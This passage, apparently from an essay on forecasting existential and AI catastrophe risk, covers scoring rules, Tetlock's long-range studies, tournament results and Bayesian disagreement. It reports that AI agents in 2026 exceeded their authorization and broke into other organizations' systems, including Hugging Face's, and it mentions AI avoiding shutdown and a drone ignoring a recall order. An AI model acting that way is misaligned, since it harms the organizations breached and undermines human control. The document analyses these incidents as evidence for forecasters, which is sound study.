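She scores 0.1², or 0.01, if there is no attack and (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if there is one. Lower scores are better: a perfect forecast gets 0, a completely confident mistake gets 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

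The logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and lower scores are again better. She scores −ln(0.9), or 0.105, if there is no attack and −ln(0.1), or 2.3, if there is one. The table adds two colleagues who thought the attack less likely.

| Forecast | Brier, no attack | Brier, attack | Logarithmic, no attack | Logarithmic, attack |
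|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 |

If nothing happens, the colleagues who said 1% and one in a million get nearly the same score under either rule. If the attack happens, their logarithmic scores are far apart, but their Brier scores are still close, even though one gave it ten thousand times the probability the other did. Anyone who said zero would then get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which later forecasts could not offset.

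Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher scores are better. Someone who is 80% sure would average 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) by saying so, but 0.80 by claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she would average 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

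Researchers also check calibration, or whether the events a forecaster rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough to show skill. Suppose wars break out in 10 of 100 countries. One forecaster gives every country a 10% chance. Her rival gives 20 countries a 40% chance, and 8 of them have wars. He gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of them do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but he has a much better idea of where the wars will be. His average Brier score is 0.0675, and hers is 0.09.

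Calibration is hard to check when the probabilities are small. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen either, so the absence of any events is only weak evidence about which probability was right.

### What Tetlock found, from one month to 25 years ahead

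Philip Tetlock's first large project, *Expert Political Judgment*, mostly tested specialists on political events one to five years away. The specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat simple base rates on changes of leader, government policy and the economy. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects the claim, often made, that these results prove experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The project didn't show that random guessing would have worked as well, and it had no data on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond five years.

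Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. That suits a contest, since questions with near-certain answers do little to show who forecasts better. But the tournament's superforecasters therefore earned their reputation on questions quite unlike those about mass death.

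Forecasts of events decades away are harder to grade. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess, and that the information needed to check others may be missing or untrustworthy.

Tetlock asked precise long-range questions in 1988 and 1997 that he could grade by 2022. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions.

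Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists in border disputes and secession scored 0.097, slightly worse than the 0.092 of everyone else. Everyone did worse on more distant dates, especially on borders. So some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, but expertise helps in only some subjects.

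Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The events weren't very rare either. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, so the study couldn't show which forecasters could tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

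The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave averages of 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25 years, and the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. Whenever experts give a danger a lower probability than other people do, the experts will score worse if it happens.

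The 25 years without a nuclear attack are also weak evidence about who was right. Someone who put the risk at 11% gave that outcome an 89% chance, and someone who put it at 18% gave it an 82% chance. The likelihood ratio in favor of the lower estimate is only 0.89 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.09.

Forecasts over several periods can at least be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, the risk over a longer period is

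1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(number of years)

A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to a 63% risk over a century. At a constant rate, the specialists' 11% over 25 years implies about 37% over 100 years, and their average answer was 40%. The others' 18% implies 55%, but they answered 42%. This is only a rough check, because it uses group averages and the risk may change over time. The specialists seem to have handled accumulating risk better, but that doesn't show that their estimates were accurate.

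### The tournament questions that have resolved

The 2022 persuasion tournament included questions about both the near future and the next century, partly to find out whether accurate near-term forecasters have distinctive views on the long term. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the answers.

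Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the progress that occurred. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
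| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a single yes-or-no forecast, the Olympiad result gives the superforecasters a logarithmic score of 3.8 and the experts 2.5. Both are worse than the 0.7 that anyone could get by saying 50%.

Grey and Segerie describe a similar result from a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, in which professional superforecasters greatly underestimated future scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In his follow-up for 2023, forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts expected even less. In the tournament, superforecasters expected less progress than AI experts did, so neither group has been consistently better at predicting AI.

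The tournament's forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

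Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Even the median of everyone's answers didn't beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is also very accurate for rare disasters during periods when none occurs.

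Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so people can't defend a low or a high estimate by saying that the most accurate forecasters agree with it. However, the forecasters who were best at predicting other forecasters gave lower estimates of AI-caused extinction.

Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and errors on them are correlated. Someone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so the three misses may reflect one mistake. More questions resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

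### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method the tournament used for dates after 2030. The paper proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person more the closer their answer is to the other group's median.

They illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. They win only if all three give the same answer. Once they all agree on any of these answers, none of them can gain by switching, so the prize alone doesn't reward careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and hard work leads everyone to the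 same answer, they can be sure of matching that person only by working hard too.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, which measure accuracy, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group was entered in a random draw. On the main measure, the group paid to match the panel was about as accurate as the group paid for Brier scores, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which also considered how wide a range of outcomes people expected, the group paid to match the panel did slightly worse.

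A second study, in August 2020, is closer to how people would use the method for catastrophes. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how thirteen policies or sets of policies would change the total. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in very similar orders. This agreement did not ensure accurate forecasts of deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year, almost three times as many.

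The method has other weaknesses, several of which Karger and colleagues discuss. A forecaster who believes the risk from AI is 20% but expects the other group to say 1% can earn more by saying 1%. After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much. Forecasters may also be lazy, or cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group.

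Someone who has found useful evidence may ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But people who read the same websites don't search independently. A forecaster may also have an unusual argument that she doubts the other group would accept even after reading it.

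Narayanan and Kapoor add that effort brings people closer to the truth only when there is evidence to find, and they doubt that there is enough evidence about AI extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written by the method's designers, says that the gains in knowledge may be small and may apply only to the next one to five years, but that even this could save many lives.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

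Even a long record of graded forecasts may not reveal who exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, and F always reports it. G does the same unless it is below 1%, when he reports 1%, even if the true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F and G would have to answer about 100 million questions before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

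The numbers are this large partly because only 1 question in 100 has a true probability below 1%. On those questions, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about 0.0025, or 0.000025 when averaged over all the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically changes it by about 0.3. Luck changes the average score over *N* questions by about 0.3 ÷ √*N*, which falls to 0.000025 only after more than 100 million questions. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, and an actual 95% chance would require several times more questions.

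But they assume that F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from who got the easier set. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and that luck cancels out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so the following arithmetic is new, but it uses their other assumptions.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, and forecaster F says 0.5% while forecaster G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about 0.005. If it does happen, F's score is worse by 0.69, because G gave it twice the probability. In 200 such questions, the event happens once on average. F gains about 1.00 on the other 199 questions and loses 0.69 on that one, finishing 0.31 ahead.

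For any true probability *p* below 1%, F's average lead per question under the logarithmic score is

*p* × ln(*p* ÷ 0.01) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ 0.99)

Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1%, this is about 0.0025. The average squared difference between their scores is also about 0.0025, so luck has a standard deviation of about √0.0025, or 0.05, per question. After *n* of these rare-event questions, F leads by 0.0025 × *n* on average, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √*n*. Using a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

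0.0025 × *n* = 1.645 × 0.05 × √*n*

√*n* = 32.9

*n* ≈ 1,080

Under the Brier score, F's average lead for a given *p* is (0.01 − *p*)². The lead averages 0.000033 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.00058. The same calculation then gives *n* ≈ 810. If only 1 question in 100 is about a rare event, both values of *n* are 100 times larger.

| Score | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
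|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 108,000 | About 1,080 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | About 81,000 | About 810 |

The new figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. In 1,000 questions with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, only about five of the events would happen, and a bell curve approximates such a small count poorly. Still, a contest with 1,000 questions is possible, unlike one with a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic when they say that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers.

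Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if she were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. But if she said 1 in 100,000 instead, the same test would take about 300,000 events. A long contest could expose someone who habitually says 1%, but it couldn't settle arguments about much smaller risks.

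Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because it heavily penalizes a very low forecast if the event happens. An unsure forecaster will indeed choose a number toward the high end of her range, but that number isn't necessarily inflated. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Her best report under either scoring rule is the average, about 5%, which is also the fair price for a bet on the event. The scoring rule hasn't made her overstate the risk, although a reader who takes 5% as a typical value in her range will misunderstand her.

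### What a contest on rare events could test

An organizer could write 1,000 questions about events that each seem to have less than a 1% chance of happening within a year, such as a particular dam failing, an army overthrowing a particular government, or a robot killing someone at a particular factory. All the forecasters would answer the same questions. The organizer would have to avoid including too many events with a shared cause, because she would learn little more from a storm that broke ten dams than from a storm that broke one. She could compare the forecasters' scores even though she wouldn't know the true probabilities.

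An army could use such a contest to learn whether an adviser's small probabilities deserve more trust than a colleague's. If events the adviser put at 1 in 200 happened about that often, and events she put at 1 in 2,000 happened much less often, she would have a skill that the Good Judgment Project's questions weren't designed to measure.

The contest couldn't show whether that skill carries over to a robot catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because knowing about elections doesn't help with predicting aliens. A robot catastrophe has more in common with dam failures and coups than an alien landing does, since it could involve neglected maintenance or a struggle for power. But it could also depend on how a new kind of AI system behaves once it controls weapons,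 and questions about dams wouldn't test an adviser's judgment of that. Even expertise in the subject may not be enough, since the specialists in border disputes forecast border changes no better than other people did.

Waiting for the outcome may not settle the matter either. Suppose one adviser gives a machine takeover by 2100 a 1% chance, another gives it 20%, and a listener considers them equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without a takeover, the likelihood ratio favoring the lower estimate is 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. That raises the listener's confidence in the lower estimate only from 50% to about 55%.

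## Does new evidence bring the estimates together?

New evidence may not help people who can't tell which forecaster has more skill, because it can push two estimates further apart. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of a machine takeover this century at 1%, and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%. Both then learn of an event that they think is three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic's estimate rises to 2.9% and the worried forecaster's to 43%. They agree about what the event means, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40.

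More events of the same kind would eventually bring them together, provided that the events are independent.

| Events so far | Skeptic | Worried forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 42.9% | 40 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 87.1% | 66 |
| 5 | 71.1% | 98.4% | 27 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1 |

Bayesians say that enough evidence "washes out" the priors. The worried forecaster's odds are about 25 times the skeptic's in every row, but their probabilities are nearly equal once both are close to 100%. Reassuring events also bring the estimates together. After five events with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, they would be 0.004% and 0.1%. But a government may have to act after one alarming event, when the estimates are further apart than at the start.

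They may also disagree about how an event should change their estimates. Suppose an armed drone ignores a recall order during an exercise. The worried forecaster expects such a failure in 60% of the futures that end in a takeover and 20% of the others, so her likelihood ratio is 3. The skeptic thinks early failures frighten armies into adding safeguards, so he expects such a failure in 20% of the futures that end in a takeover and 60% of the others, which makes his ratio 1/3. Her estimate rises to 43% and his falls to 0.3%, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

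The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians who start with identical priors must end up with identical estimates once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this theorem but notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. The skeptic and the worried forecaster don't share a prior, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

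### Two theories that fit the same history

A 2026 forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that estimates for some dangers may never converge. The writer accepts Bayesian reasoning, and calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because every new measurement of an orbit is direct evidence about it. The writer thinks the chance that AI kills everyone is not canonical.

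One theory might hold that AI systems will turn on people once they are capable enough, and another that they never will. Both theories predict that this year will pass without a takeover. If there is no takeover, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1, so anyone who favored one theory in January will favor it about as much in December. The writer calls this "evidential screening".

A Bayesian can average the theories instead of choosing one, but the average depends on the weights. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% under a dangerous theory and 1% under a safe one. Someone who thinks the dangerous theory is 16 times as likely as the safe one will say 47%, and someone who thinks the reverse will say 4%. If the ratio is *r* to 1 in one person's view and 1 to *r* in the other's, the gap between their estimates is

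(50% − 1%) × (*r* − 1) ÷ (*r* + 1)

which gets closer to the full 49 points as *r* grows.

The writer derives such weights from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that assigns higher priors to theories with shorter computer programs. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, so a theory four bits longer gets one-sixteenth the prior. But a program's length depends on the programming language. The writer imagines a language built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas, in which a takeover is simple to describe. Safe outcomes might be simpler to describe in a language built around a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares creating superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

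A translation program of fixed length can convert any theory from one language to the other, which limits how much the choice of language can matter. The writer accepts this, and says the argument doesn't allow people to pick any number they like. But nobody knows how long the translation between two views of AI would be, and the writer offers Bostrom and Yudkowsky only as illustrations. In his paper, Bostrom works out what to do for probabilities of doom from 1% to 99%, without defending a particular one.

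The post also argues that the same evidence can push people in opposite directions. If a new AI system found many unknown security flaws in software, one person might conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the discovery will prompt governments to regulate AI.

In a simple version of the post's model, each piece of evidence either multiplies or divides the gap in odds by 3. A gap of about 25 to 1 is then roughly three steps wide. If a share *q* of the evidence widens the gap, each piece closes it by 1 − 2*q* steps on average, so the average number of pieces needed is

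3 ÷ (1 − 2*q*)

That is 3 pieces if all the evidence narrows the gap, 15 if 40% of it widens the gap, and 150 if 49% does. Above 50%, the gap tends to grow and may never close. The result therefore depends heavily on *q*, which the writer doesn't measure.

### Does the likelihood ratio have to stay near 1?

The main theorem in the post's mathematical appendix assumes evidential screening, the condition that the likelihood ratio stays near 1 ("If screening holds"). The appendix doesn't prove that this condition is met. The theorem shows that estimates will remain far apart if the evidence can't distinguish the theories and people weight those theories very differently. Whether the evidence can distinguish them depends on the theories.

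For some theories, new evidence clearly can't bring the estimates together. If danger begins only with machines far more capable than any that exist, we can learn nothing about it from years without a catastrophe today, just as people could learn nothing about a takeover from the safe years of the early factory robots.

Other theories imply some danger every year. Suppose one theory gives a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.01%. Ten quiet years favor the lower-risk theory by a ratio of only 1.2, and fifty favor it by 2.7, but a thousand favor it by more than 500 million to 1. The writer's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would never outweigh the priors is true only if the higher-risk theory also predicts a thousand safe years.

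Some researchers would give years without a catastrophe even less weight as evidence, because if everyone had died, nobody would be left to observe it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues against the claim that this biases estimates based on the historical record. If Thomas is right, the ratios above need no correction for it.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) sets out a standard result that may seem to refute the post. If someone averages over a set of theories that includes the true one, her predictions of the next observation will converge on the correct probabilities, except in cases with a total probability of zero. Two people who do this will eventually agree about the next observation, even if their priors were very different. But the result doesn't specify how long this will take. They could also agree that next year will be safe and still disagree about 2090.

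Theories of AI also predict things other than catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' probability that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad was about 3.7 times the superforecasters', so when AI did reach it, the result favored the experts' view of AI progress by that ratio. The result is less direct evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but someone who had put the risk low only because she expected slow progress should have raised her estimate.

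The two readings of the security flaws can also be tested. Someone who finds the flaws reassuring expects governments to respond to them. If several years pass and no government has acted, that counts against her reading.

### Losses that have to last forever

Definitions of existential catastrophe often include a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The post also argues that nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a finite time, because permanent means that humanity never recovers. Suppose a forecaster simulates thousands of futures and counts how many end in permanent loss. She has to stop each simulation at some point, and if she stops after 10,000 years, she will misclassify a future in which humanity recovers in year 10,001.

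The writer argues that reducing such errors in a program requires increasingly detailed rules, which neither calculation nor data can supply. People with different theories will therefore write different rules and end up estimating the probabilities of different events.

An event can have a definite probability even if no finite number of observations could confirm it. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, no finite number of tosses could confirm that it lands tails every time from some toss onward, but the probability of this is exactly zero.

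Forecasters can also set a time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI counted a collapse as unrecoverable if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Nobody will be able to check this, but the forecasters know which event they are estimating. Greaves prefers a definition in terms of lost expected value, which removes the need to wait, though people can then disagree about which probabilities to use.

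Most robot-driven catastrophes would leave survivors who could check whether a forecast was right. For example, they could count the deaths to determine whether machines had killed more than a million people in one year.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute's study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tests whether discussion closes the gap in practice. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

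The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarize each other's views and look for questions whose answers would change their minds, usually questions that would resolve by 2030. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts and chose four for more careful forecasts.

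| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Only part of this small change came from the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since each side could accurately summarize the other's best arguments.

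One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would give the skeptics the real demonstration they wanted instead of theoretical arguments. Years of progress without one would reassure the worried participants. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

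That sounds discouraging, but it is partly a consequence of how Bayesian reasoning works. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A skeptic at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The report gives the example of a worried person at 25% who considers a question that has a 20% chance of resolving as yes. She would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

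0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A large change of mind is possible, but she can't expect it in advance.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides changes among the skeptics. If the median skeptic's estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap between the final medians would shrink by only about 5%, though such an increase could still change a policy.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected it in 2450. If this disagreement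 about timing explains much of the gap, events before 2030 were very unlikely to close it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Many participants thought they would change their estimates if their peers did. This makes sense if the peers have learned something new, but it could also keep a group in agreement when its members are wrong.

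The study had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond. Researchers who work with their opponents on other subjects don't often give up their views either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

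### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many AI experts are skeptical of the risk because they don't know the research on AI safety. Field asked 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can always be switched off by its users. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might try to preserve itself and escape control.

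Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew such terms were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

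These correlations don't show that learning about the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Some were also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field got most of the survey's safety researchers from a single fellowship program, and only about 10% of people who received the survey by email replied.

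Field also tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the Institute's skeptics spent 80 hours studying the risk and still ended up at 0.12%. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some experts have never taken the risk seriously, but it can't explain the views of these skeptics.

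*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of the premises in a popular podcast's debates about AI, traces the disagreement over existential risk mainly to beliefs about cause and effect, and less to moral values. For example, the two sides disagree about whether an AI system's behavior comes from its design or emerges unplanned. This is somewhat encouraging, because experiments can test such beliefs.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

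In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorized, and some broke into other organizations' computer systems, including Hugging Face's in July. These incidents seem to be the kind of evidence skeptics had asked for.

The forecaster who arrived at 8.8% gave a 20% chance to the theory that capable AI systems tend to seek power. She put the probability of a million deaths at 40% if the theory is true and 1% if it isn't. Suppose she thinks an intrusion like the one in July had a 60% chance of happening by now if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the theory's probability to 43% and her estimate of the chance of a million deaths to 17.7%.

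Someone who sees AI as a tool might have expected the intrusion just as strongly. On that view, an agent with a badly specified task and weak barriers will do whatever the task seems to require, even if it doesn't want power. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the estimate stays at 8.8%. A third person might lower her estimate because she thinks the incidents will make companies improve their controls before anything worse happens.

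Investigators can find evidence that favors one of these readings. They can check whether an agent was pursuing its assigned task, whether it tried to stop people from shutting it down, and whether such incidents become rarer after companies add safeguards.

The number of incidents can be misleading, though. If the forecaster counted three similar intrusions as independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by 27 and arrive at 35%. But if the agents were trained similarly, or escaped through similar mistakes in setting up the tests, the second and third intrusions add little to what she learned from the first.

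All these incidents involved software, not robots. They are evidence about whether an AI agent will enter a computer system without permission, which could be one step toward taking over a fleet of armed drones. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could keep the drones armed, charged and flying while an army tried to stop it. A forecaster should therefore raise her estimate for cyberattacks more than for robot-driven catastrophe.

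After an incident, people can easily interpret it to fit their existing views. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that people who disagree agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own.

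The worried forecaster and the skeptic could agree that before an AI system used armed robots to kill a million people, it would probably take control of a few such robots against their operators' wishes. Suppose a takeover like this has a 90% chance of happening by 2040 if the forecaster's theory is right, and a 10% chance if the skeptic's is. A takeover by then would favor the forecaster's theory by 9 to 1, and the absence of one would favor the skeptic's by the same ratio. Either way, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would become 90% confident in one of them.

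The Institute's participants spent eight weeks looking for such events, and the best ones they found were expected to close only a small part of the gap. But they mostly considered events before 2030, and the organizers didn't ask them how several surprising events together would change their estimates. The post's remedy therefore remains promising, although finding events that both sides accept is harder than the post suggests.

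### Reporting a range instead of a number

If the evidence doesn't settle whether the probability is 1% or 20%, a forecaster may think the honest answer is "1% to 20%". Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. She has a set of credences instead of a single one, and she applies Bayes' rule to each when she learns something new.

Having an imprecise probability is different from being unsure which figure is right. Someone who thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely to be correct has a single credence of 10.5%, and should bet accordingly. A forecaster with an imprecise probability won't say how likely each figure is, because she thinks she has no grounds for doing so.

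A forecaster can use a range to show how uncertain she is, which she can't do with a single number. She could give a narrow range for asteroid impacts and a wide one for a machine takeover, so nobody would mistake her guess about the takeover for a measurement. A range also describes how some people bet. Someone who would pay at most 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, and wouldn't sell one for less than 30 cents, in effect has a range of 2% to 30%.

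The economist Charles Manski developed a related idea, called partial identification, for cases where the data narrow an answer to a region but not a point. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies it to AI. The evidence determines the region, and each person's prior determines a point within it. Reporting the whole region shows how much the evidence has settled and how much of each forecast comes from the forecaster's prior.

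But a range may not narrow as evidence arrives. After an event with a likelihood ratio of 3, a range of 1% to 20% widens to 2.9% to 43%. The problem is worse for a forecaster who tries to be completely open-minded by including every probability above 0 and below 100%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, her set still includes 50%, because one of her old credences had odds of 1 to 1,000. Every other probability in her set remains for the same reason, so her range never shrinks.

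She can learn only if she rules out some probabilities at the start, but a lower limit of 1% instead of 0.1% is as hard to justify as a single estimate. The limits also reflect only the theories she has considered, which is why Samotsvety kept a separate category for causes that nobody had listed.

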